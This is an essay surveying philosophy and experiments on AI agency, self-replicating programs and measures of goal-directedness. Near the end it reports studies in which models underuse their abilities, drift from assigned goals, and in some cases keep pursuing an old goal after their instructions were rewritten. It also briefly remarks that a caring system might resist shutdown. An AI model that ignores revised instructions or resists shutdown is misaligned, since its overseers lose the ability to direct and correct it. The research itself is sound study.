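"On the Morality of Artificial Agents," a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, defines an agent as a system that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system could meet all three criteria without intending anything. Floridi later described current AI as a new form of agency without human-like intelligence.

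Adaptability is an odd requirement for agency. The numbers inside a language model stay fixed after training, so all it can use from earlier in a conversation is the text. If agency required adaptability, a chess program that stopped learning yesterday would have stopped being an agent then, even if it played exactly the same moves today. People with severe amnesia learn very little from what happens to them, but they can still act, for example by making a cup of tea.

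Wissuchek and Zschech add a fourth requirement, normativity, which they take from *Defining Agency*. They find that systems based on large models meet all four requirements more fully than earlier kinds of AI. But by normativity they mean only that goals guide what the system does, and they acknowledge that users initially set those goals. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde required the norm to be the system's own. Many things that the original requirement would exclude count as agents under the weaker one.

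In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency", Patrick Butlin argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. These systems try actions and receive a numerical reward when they go well. A program in a maze, for example, might get a point for reaching the exit and gradually come to favour the turns that led there. Butlin thinks systems that also use a model of their surroundings to look ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. If you block the usual corridor and the program's model includes the change, the program can work out another route at once, while one without a model would have to relearn the maze by trial and error.

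A reinforcement learner is a single system that changes its own behaviour because of what that behaviour led to, whereas no strand of RNA in Spiegelman's tubes ever changed what it did. It may be unclear whether the RNA molecule or its lineage was responding to reasons, but the same doubt needn't arise about a program learning to get through a maze, although a person chose what would earn it points.

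Leonard Dung's "Understanding Artificial Agency" replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its abilities. Dung compares systems by how goal-directed and autonomous they are, how directly they can affect the world, how far ahead they can plan, and whether they can act for reasons. A chess program, for example, plans well but affects little beyond the board, while a thermostat heats a room without planning at all. A profile describes machines better than a yes or no would. It doesn't specify how much of each ability a thing needs before it acts at all, but Dung could reply, as Dennett might, that there is no exact amount.

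### Intentions without consciousness

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept that acting implies having intentions, but they use this to argue that ChatGPT has intentions. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question is an action, so ChatGPT has intentions, and by similar steps they credit it with beliefs, desires and knowledge. They deliberately leave consciousness out of their argument. If they are right and ChatGPT isn't conscious, the second premise is false.

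You could object that ChatGPT "answers" only in the loose sense in which a calculator does. According to Freire and colleagues, Cappelen and Dever contrast modern systems with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's words into questions, because the impression that ELIZA is saying something soon wears off, while with a large language model it lasts. Freire and colleagues point out that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't show that people are right to see a mind behind them. A better imitation would also produce a more lasting impression.

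We may learn more by looking inside a model than by talking to it. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its behaviour changed. Levin's group got the same kind of evidence from flatworms. The Othello experiment shows that a system can contain something that works rather like a belief about the board, but not that the model wants to win, since the researchers trained it only to predict legal moves.

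In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), List argues that an AI system could have intentions, and even free will, without being conscious. He defines a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of how things should be, or a ranking of possible outcomes. Neither definition includes experience. For free will, he requires that the system act on its beliefs and desires, that it have alternatives to choose from, and that those beliefs and desires control what it does.

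He spells out control using two conditions. Suppose an AI agent books you a flight to Oslo. Its goal controlled the booking if:

- Without that goal, it would not have booked the flight.
- With that goal, it would also have booked the flight in other, similar circumstances, such as when the airline had redesigned its website.

The exact numbers inside the system would differ on the new website, but the goal and the booking would be the same. In such a case, the goal explains the booking better than any particular set of numbers does.

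List borrows the intentional stance from Dennett but uses it more cautiously. For Dennett, anything you can predict well from that stance is by definition an intentional system. For List, successful prediction is only evidence that the system is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't make them able to. The evidence is especially good when we can't properly explain the system in any other way.

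Thermostats fail this test because a mechanical explanation of their behavior is enough. List thinks the same is true of a chess computer, since a rule that takes each position to the next would describe it without referring to choice. But he admits in a footnote that if the rule has to refer to which positions the computer "prefers", the description still involves choice.

Dennett's molecules don't act by this standard either, since chemistry explains what the Qβ replicase copies at least as well as Eigen's talk of passwords does. Some AI systems may therefore meet the standard even though no laboratory replicator does.

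But whether we *need* to mention goals depends partly on our ability to explain the system in other ways. List thinks talk of agency is justified when a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible. Suppose researchers later found a short mechanical explanation of everything an AI agent does. It would be strange to conclude that the agent stopped acting when they found it. List can reply that the earlier evidence was misleading. But then he has to say what it was evidence of, and his best answer is an inner state that represents an outcome and controls behaviour in the way he describes. Researchers can look for such a state directly, as they did in the Othello model.

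List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. It isn't necessary because a philosophical zombie, which behaves just as a conscious person does but feels nothing, would meet all three of his conditions, and it isn't sufficient because a being that passively had experiences and controlled nothing would meet none of them. Searle would say that the zombie has only as-if intentions. The example doesn't refute Searle, but he needs the connection principle to deny that the zombie has real intentions, and that principle is at least as disputable as anything List assumes.

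### Whose purposes are they?

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that AI systems don't act. He requires an agent to have, among other things, an intention of its own, an internal representation of its situation, and a moment of conscious decision. He says AI systems get their "intentions" from outside. ChatGPT's answers vary because its developers built in some randomness. When a system doesn't do what its makers want, they modify it, as they would any other tool. He also worries that calling AI systems agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities responsible for them.

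Rehak's worry about responsibility is reasonable, but it isn't a reason to deny that the systems act. A dog acts when it bites someone, yet the law can hold its owner responsible. The Othello experiment also counts against Rehak's statement that internal representation is "not present at all".

People set the goals of AI agents, but this proves less than Rehak thinks. The bacterium's goals came from natural selection, and many of ours come from employers. A soldier who carries out an order he would never have given is still acting. Dennett's hibernation robot likewise forms its own plans to serve somebody else's purposes. Rehak could say that the soldier, unlike the robot, makes the order his own by deciding to obey. If so, the important question is how a system handles a goal, rather than where the goal came from.

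Barandiaran and Almendros object for a different reason. They say that a bare language model is driven entirely by the prompt, the text it receives, and has no internal memory, desires or goals. They compare it to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Engineers try to compensate by adding memory stores, planning methods, self-checking, tools and other agents. The comparison is curious because Leonard obviously acts. He wants something even when he isn't looking at a note, and the model apparently doesn't.

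The point about prompts is weaker. List answers that a system may be an agent while it works on a task and dormant the rest of the time, a bit like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. Such a drone would need very little prompting.

*Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), by Johannes Jaeger, argues that the architecture of AI is "too flat" for agency, however large the models become. Organisms have what he calls hierarchical circularity. In a cell, for example, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. A language model's output does not build the computer it runs on. Jaeger would avoid the term "AI agent".

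Jaeger, like Barandiaran and Almendros, does not need the argument from consciousness. A bacterium has a circular architecture even if it feels nothing, and a machine could in principle be conscious and still have a flat one.

| Position | Do AI systems act? | Which premise does it deny? |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders | Some do | Acting requires intentions |
| Butlin | Reinforcement learners do, at least minimally | Acting requires intentions |
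| Dung | To different degrees | Acting requires intentions |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, sophisticated language models do | Intentions require consciousness |
| List | Some may | Intentions require consciousness |
| Rehak | No | None |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | A bare language model does not | None, but they have other grounds |
| Jaeger | No | None, but he has other grounds |

### Programs that copy themselves

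AI agents are rather unlike Dennett's first macromolecules, which multiplied and had no designers. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes a much closer counterpart. Researchers at Google and the University of Chicago filled a "soup" with random computer code to see whether programs that copy themselves would appear.

The soup contained 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In BFF, the programming language used, only ten of a byte's 256 possible values are instructions. These can move two pointers along the string, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a stretch of code. The other values do nothing.

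In each round, or epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, and ran the result as a single program. It then cut the halves apart and put them back. Because the code acted on the same string that contained it, programs could overwrite themselves and each other. The researchers didn't score or reward the programs.

In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, the soup changed abruptly within 16,000 epochs and filled with self-copying programs. In one run that the researchers traced in detail, the first such program appeared at around epoch 2,355. A typical one consists mainly of a short loop that copies a byte of the program into the other half of the string, moves both pointers and repeats. One example copied itself backwards, but the copy worked because the program read the same in both directions.

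The researchers then tried to rule out luck. They normally changed 0.024 per cent of the bytes at random, but self-copying programs took over about as often without these changes. When they stopped after 128 epochs, a takeover had happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the programs were rarely there from the start. Even when the researchers put a self-copier into the soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time. If a self-copier is the second half of a pair, the first half may destroy it.

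They concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from the same Google team, cast doubt on this. They had built a detector that could recognise a self-copying program before it spread. It runs a program alongside random partners, passes the result on through five generations, and checks how much of the original survives. They used it to count how many programs they had to test, on average, before finding the first self-copier:

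| How the programs arose | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Running pairs of programs together | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup itself tends to write | 1,700,000 |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

Running programs together was about six times as efficient at finding self-copiers as picking bytes at random, but including more instructions worked far better. The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers exactly one program apart. Knierim and colleagues also prevented the soup from combining copied pieces into longer ones beyond a set limit. Self-copying programs still appeared, but they no longer took over. So interaction between programs isn't an especially good way to find a self-copier, but a self-copier can't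 spread without it. This fits Dennett's account of reasons in hindsight, since the first copying loop may be an accident.

Whether self-copiers appear also depends on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single instruction can copy itself, they appeared in almost all runs within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, they never appeared, even after billions of executions. The shortest self-copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long, and the shortest in a modified version of the language was 25 bytes. When they put one of these into the soup, it often took over. They suspect that programs this long are too unlikely to arise by chance.

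These programs match Dennett's description of the first macromolecules better than any laboratory RNA does, because they go through whole cycles of copying, which QT45 has yet to do. Anyone who thinks that self-replication made molecules into agents should also accept that a 64-byte string performs actions, or explain why it matters that the molecules were made of atoms.

One might answer that the string does nothing by itself, because a separate program, the interpreter, reads it and carries out its instructions. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that this interpreter is fixed, whereas in Nils Barricelli's earlier system, the norms themselves defined the interactions. Like the Qβ replicase, the interpreter does the copying for something that can't copy itself. But the viral RNA that the replicase copies serves only as a template, while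 the string contains step-by-step instructions for copying it.

The self-copying programs also lack one of Dennett's four marks of action. Their copying can go wrong and their loops are systematic, but they respond to almost nothing. A self-copier overwrites its partner whatever the partner contains, and it does nothing to avoid being in the vulnerable half of a pair. An AI agent that reads an error message and tries something else is far more responsive, even though people built it and gave it its task. So having purposes that nobody assigned doesn't by itself make something more of an agent.

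### What there is to lose

Comparing these programs and AI agents with living things raises two further questions: what a thing stands to lose, and what keeps it going.

| | Qβ virus | Bacterium | Self-copying program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where its purposes come from | Natural selection | Natural selection | Selection in the soup | Its training and whoever sets the task |
| What it stands to lose | Its line | Its life and its line | Its line | Little, while there are other copies |
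| What keeps it going | Its host's machinery | Its own metabolism | The interpreter and the computer | Computers, electricity and engineers |
| Does it represent a goal? | No | Doubtful | No | Arguably |

The bacterium is the only one of the four that maintains itself, so the self-maintenance account counts it as an agent and excludes the others. An AI agent might order spare parts for its own computer if someone gave it the money and the task. That would be a step towards self-maintenance, but the agent would be doing it because someone had asked it to.

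Dennett thought that having little to lose was a serious obstacle for AI. In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (2019), he recalls asking his students to design a robot that could sign a binding contract in its own right. The robot would lose little by breaking its promise. Being locked up would hardly bother it, and taking it apart wouldn't kill it if its software and data survived elsewhere. He asks us to imagine that people were backed up every week. You could dive off a high bridge on Saturday and be restored on Sunday from Friday's copy, with no memory of the fall.

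This argument also applies to Dennett's molecules. Destroying one strand of RNA in Spiegelman's tubes made little difference, because billions of others carried the same sequence. If backups make a robot invulnerable, they make a replicator invulnerable too. Dennett could reply that a line of molecules can still die out, but so can a computer program if someone deletes every copy.

In any case, he was asking what would make a robot a responsible party to a contract, which takes much more than the ability to act, since small children can act but can't sign contracts. *Desire homuncularism* connects agency more directly with having something to lose. It suggests that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, doesn't really care about winning, and that modern language models may be no different. They could have rich models of the world but goals as simple as a thermostat's. A system that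 didn't care about its goals would be more like a tool, and probably easier to shut down because it would be less likely to fight for them.

This seems right about caring, but less obviously right about acting. People often do things without caring about the outcome, such as moving a stranger's chess piece because he asked them to.

### Dennett's tools

Dennett repeatedly argued that we should build AI systems as tools. In a video from around the time of *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he says we are better off with tools than with colleagues (Big Think, *AI is evolving on its own. Does that make it dangerous?*). According to Big Think's summary, he thinks giving a robot consciousness would make it more anxious but no more intelligent.

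Dennett went further in his 2019 essay, writing that AI systems were helpless in the sense of "not being agents at all", because they couldn't be "moved by reasons" presented to them. He said they didn't yet have goals, strategies or the ability to criticise themselves. His main example was Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He thought it could at best serve as one part of an agent. He accepted that a machine could in principle be as autonomous as any person, but he didn't want anyone to build one.

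By 2023 Dennett sounded much more alarmed. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes from his *Atlantic* essay "The Problem with Counterfeit People", in which he calls for a ban on AI systems that pass for human. He writes that it is possible to lose control of them because "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce", and adds that evolution isn't restricted to living things.

Dennett's view of Watson is hard to reconcile with what he had written about molecules. In 1996, he wrote that a macromolecule performs actions although it knows nothing of its reasons. In 2019, he denied that Watson was an agent at all, because no one could move it by giving it reasons. But the same is true of a macromolecule. If agency requires the ability to be moved by reasons, the molecules were never agents, and if it doesn't, Watson's lack of that ability doesn't show that Watson isn't one.

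On the most charitable reading, Dennett used "agent" in two senses, meaning only quasi-agency in 1996 and full agency like ours in 2019, when he took the phrase about reasons from Kant. On this reading, he could have said that Watson has quasi-agency, just as he called a thermostat a simple pseudoagent. "Not being agents at all" would then be an overstatement, but he was writing for a wide audience and wanted people to stop trusting machines that seem human.

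If self-replication is what gave the molecules their agency, the 2023 essay makes the problem worse, because it says that AI systems can reproduce. People normally copy these systems, but the shortened Qβ RNA also relied on an enzyme to copy it. Dennett would have to say that reproduction alone never made anything an agent. That is probably right, but then the agency of the first macromolecules would have to depend on their other marks of action, and the simplest of them may have had very few.

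Some philosophers who commented on the Daily Nous post saw a different inconsistency. They argued that if it is useful to treat a chatbot as having beliefs, Dennett's own theory implies that it has them, so he can't consistently call it counterfeit. Another commenter answered that Dennett had written about counterfeit *people* and never held that every intentional system is a person. Schliesser (2023) makes the same distinction in *Counterfeit digital persons*. Whatever is true of intentional systems in general is true of persons, but not vice versa. Dennett can therefore accept that a chatbot has beliefs to some extent and still want to ban it from posing as a person.

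Dennett's test of being moved by reasons has also become harder to apply since he died in 2024. If you tell an AI agent that its plan would delete a file you need, and it changes the plan, it has at least responded to the content of what you said, which no molecule could do. A critic might say that it only produced the text its training made likely after such a complaint, but we could describe a person's reply in terms of neurons in much the same way. It would be better to check whether the agent also gives way to bad reasons, because if it changes its plan whatever you tell it, reasons aren't what moved it.

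### Acting and being wronged

Being able to act doesn't settle whether a thing can be harmed or wronged. A newborn baby does almost nothing intentionally, but you can still wrong her. List thinks that companies can act, but few people believe that the company itself suffers when it closes. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), treat consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral standing, and argue that some AI systems may realistically have one or both in the near future. By robust agency they mean much more than a thermostat or a strand of RNA has. Freire and colleagues (2026) stress that crediting a system with competence or agency doesn't mean that it has experiences or welfare. *Desire homuncularism* holds that what matters is whether a system really cares about anything, because a system that does plausibly has interests. An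 AI agent that cared about nothing could book your flight, and you wouldn't wrong it by cancelling the trip halfway through.

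## How the pursuit of goals can be measured

You can ask whether a flight-booking program pursues a goal without settling whether it cares about anything. Computer scientists have proposed several measures of goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's tendency to bring about a particular outcome explains its behaviour. These measures are based on what the system does, or would do if circumstances changed. None of them includes experience, so a thermostat can get a positive score, while a conscious person who can't move or communicate gets none.

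### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. You watch a system move and compare two kinds of explanation. A device explanation is a list of reactions, such as turning right whenever there is a wall ahead. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best steps towards it. If you start with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule for weighing evidence gives:

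P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the average probability of the observed moves under the agent explanations, and D is their probability under the device explanations.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanations could refer only to the square ahead and the direction of the last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion ways to assign a move to every situation. The agent explanations had only four goals, one for each balloon.

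When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanations made its path about 940 times as probable as the device explanations did, so the probability that it was an agent was 99.9 per cent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one that it was a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach.

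Whether something is classified as an agent or a device depends heavily on which explanations you allow. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. It looked like a device if agents had to keep a single goal, but like an agent if they could occasionally switch goals. Another triangle followed the walls and was classified as a device. You might say that it wanted to avoid bumping into them, but this goal wasn't on the list, so it couldn't count as evidence of agency. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the probability subjective.

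### Would it do anything else?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions affected the world differently. They object that a method based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent because it happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock doesn't meet their definition, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

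Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is ice on the floor, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If you now put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. It should also do so if you leave the cheese as it was but make the ice send the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

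The mouse needs a chance to learn about the change, so you would run many rounds under the new conditions and then check whether its rule had changed. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms use experiments of this kind to identify which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

A thermostat fails the test because, if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer learns.

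An AI agent built around a language model is a less clear case. The numbers inside the model are fixed, but if a command that used to copy files starts deleting them, the agent may read the result and stop using the command. You could call this a new policy, or you could say that the agent has had one policy all along, which includes a response to that kind of result.

### One strand or a tubeful

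Kenton and colleagues don't discuss RNA, but their definition is easy to apply to Spiegelman's test tubes, where the once-useful coat gene became a burden. A single strand moved from a bacterium to a tube keeps carrying the gene, just as the thermostat keeps switching on the rewired heater, so by this definition the strand is not an agent.

But the population lost the gene. Had the experimenters kept only RNA that could still infect bacteria, the population would presumably have kept the genes for infection. A population under selection adapts to what leads to more copies, so by this definition it is an agent, or at least part of one. Selection shapes the population as the designers shaped the thermostat. Selection has no foresight, but that doesn't rule out agency, since the mouse may also learn by trial and error.

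A population of RNA molecules would fail the test if copying errors overwhelmed selection, as they did when the less accurate polymerase copied the hammerhead ribozyme. A beach where the waves have worn away the soft rocks would also fail, because none would be left to take over if the sea began to favour soft rocks. In RNA, copying errors keep supplying new variants.

The definition applies to a population only if you treat the mix of strands as its "decision" and the number of copies as the purpose of that decision. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't resolve the earlier doubt about whether a lineage of RNA does anything.

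### Scoring a mouse in bits

Matt MacDermott, who worked on *Discovering Agents*, later helped develop a different measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) points out that the earlier algorithm needs someone to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". The same situation can be drawn with or without those labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only when they are included. It also gives a yes or no answer, whereas the new measure was meant to show the degree of goal-directedness.

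Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a choice and a goal that it might serve, such as going left or right and getting cheese.
2. Work out how a chooser with that goal would behave at each level of success. At every level, assume that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Find the level that best predicts the actual choices.
4. Subtract how well blind guessing would have predicted them.

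For a single choice among *n* options, the score is:

score = max over *m* of the average of [log *m*(choice) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *m* is one of the predictions from the second step, and *m*(choice) is the probability it gave to the option the chooser took. When there are several choices, you add up the terms.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can see where it is. Give the cheese a value of +1 and its absence a value of −1. The predictions then have the form:

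*m*(cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β says how strongly the goal governs the choice. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the cheese. If the mouse goes to the cheese nine times in ten, the best prediction has β = ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the cheese a probability of exactly 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the score is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

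For two options, this is the same as 1 − H(*p*), where H is Shannon's formula for the shortest code.

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.53 |
| 8 times in 10 | 0.28 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.53 |
| Never | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report the same scores in different units, as 0.69 for a mouse that always succeeds and 0.19 for one that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

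The mouse at the bottom of the table never gets the cheese, yet it scores high because it must be avoiding the cheese very reliably. The score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that you could put a minus sign in front of the score when a system does worse than chance.

The cheese also has to change sides, because if it were always on the left, a mouse that could only turn left would score a full bit. When the cheese is on each side half the time, that mouse scores 0.

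In a larger experiment, a program had to cross a windy grid to a goal without going over a cliff. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell from 37.8 to 18.9. The program was still doing as well as it could, but reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of aiming for it. When they searched for the goal that best explained the program's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its route better.

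*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any behavior fits several possible goals. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. We also don't know whether it would still go if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. But you can answer many of these questions by changing the experiment. If you swap the cheddar for cream cheese and the mouse loses interest, you have learned something about its goal. There will always be finer distinctions you haven't tested, but this is also true when you try to work out what another person wants.

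The example of two mice is harder. If each mouse chooses where to go by guessing what the other will do, you can't score either one without a theory of how both reason, and the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. AI agents that work with people and with one another pose much the same problem.

The goal also has to leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise you could credit anything that behaves predictably with the goal of doing exactly what it does, and it would get the highest possible score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model by the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. The model has to be scored by what the text brings about.

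### How hard do language models try?

A model that fails at a task may not be able to do it, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these by comparing a model with itself:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result at full ability − random result)

In one test, models received a set of virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and had tasks such as building the tallest possible tower from two of them. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10 per cent. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model could have built an 18 cm tower at full ability but only reached 17 cm. Its score would be (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

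To estimate each model's full ability, the researchers gave it the parts of the task separately. They asked it to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated thousands of towers with errors of that size. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while 20 per cent of their moves went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted them.

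Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. Most fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, but even they seemed to fall slightly short when gathering information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first stage of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any.

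Models did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter, but encouragement didn't bring them up to their full ability. They ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, including one where their tower fell down and they could choose whether to rebuild it. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model.

The researchers measured only how well models pursued the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A low score can therefore mean that a model pursues the given goal weakly, or that it pursues another goal as well.

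### Keeping to a goal

An agent that works for hours also has to keep the same goal. In the experiments of *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), every agent tended to drift away from its goal over long tasks when other goals competed for its attention. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. Each one managed a fictional investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to reduce emissions instead. They measured drift as follows:

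drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (R − W) / T

R is the money in stocks that serve the goal, W is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and T is the total budget. If an agent has 80 per cent of its budget in the right stocks and 20 per cent in the wrong ones, its drift is 0.2.

Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed zero or almost zero drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted, and gave them the record of its choices. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini usually drifted even further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

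In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini was first instructed to pursue lower emissions, which it did for 32 steps. Only GPT-5.1 then consistently got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the old ones. It is hard to say whether they had partly taken on another goal or were just continuing a pattern, and we can't tell from the share of money in each kind of stock.

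### A useless key

Since quite different processes can produce the same behaviour, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that we should look at the mechanisms behind it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both behaviour and mechanisms. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate grids to a goal square, one move at a time.

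The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. If a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its bad moves were towards the key. They suspect it had learned from texts about games that keys are worth having.

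Arghal and colleagues also trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the numbers inside the language model. This network got up to about 75 per cent of the squares right and usually placed the model and its goal near their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They take this as evidence that many of the mistakes came from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

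That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. There are only four possible moves, so a move that is wrong on the real grid will sometimes be right on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did. And when the researchers altered the model's internal numbers at a single layer, its moves didn't change, whereas such changes did affect behaviour in the Othello experiment. It is still uncertain whether the model uses the map they found to choose its moves.

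### Whose frame and whose goal?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference, which consists of four choices:

- Where the system ends. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which you can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Which causes to consider when you ask whether the system is the source of what it does.
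- Which goals are meaningful. You could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20°C wants the room to be at 20°C, or that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock.
- Which changes count as adapting. A program that follows a fixed rule responds differently to different inputs, but always responds to the same input in the same way.

They don't offer a formal proof, but the measures above support their claim. The wandering triangle counted as an agent or a device depending on whether agents could change their minds, and the thermostat counted as an agent only together with its designers.

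Abel and colleagues go further and call these choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once you have chosen one, you can be wrong about how fast a train is going. Some frames are also better than others. Counting a blind man's stick as part of him may help you predict what he will notice on the pavement, but crediting a rock with a wish to look like a rock doesn't help you predict anything. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they help us predict and explain.

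They also take their list of conditions from *Defining Agency*, which requires a system to separate itself from its surroundings without an observer's help. A bacterium builds its own membrane, so a biologist doesn't have to decide where its boundary is. An AI agent's boundary is much less obvious. It could include just the language model, or also the code that runs it, its stored notes and the computer.

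None of these measures shows that a goal is the system's own. If you steer a toy mouse to the cheese by remote control, the toy scores 1 bit for every choice, just as a live mouse would. Kenton and colleagues' test handles this case better, because the toy adapts to changes only while you hold the controls. But an AI agent could pass that test by itself while pursuing only what its user asked for. López-Díaz and Gershenson warn that if we see agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, we can no longer distinguish norms that a system generates from functions that a user gives it.

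One way to test where a model's goal comes from is to change its instructions and see whether the goal changes too. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote their instructions as if the goal had always been to reduce emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as you would expect if the goal came entirely from the prompt. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 went on pursuing profit. This could be an early sign of a goal of their own, or they may not have detected the change in instructions.
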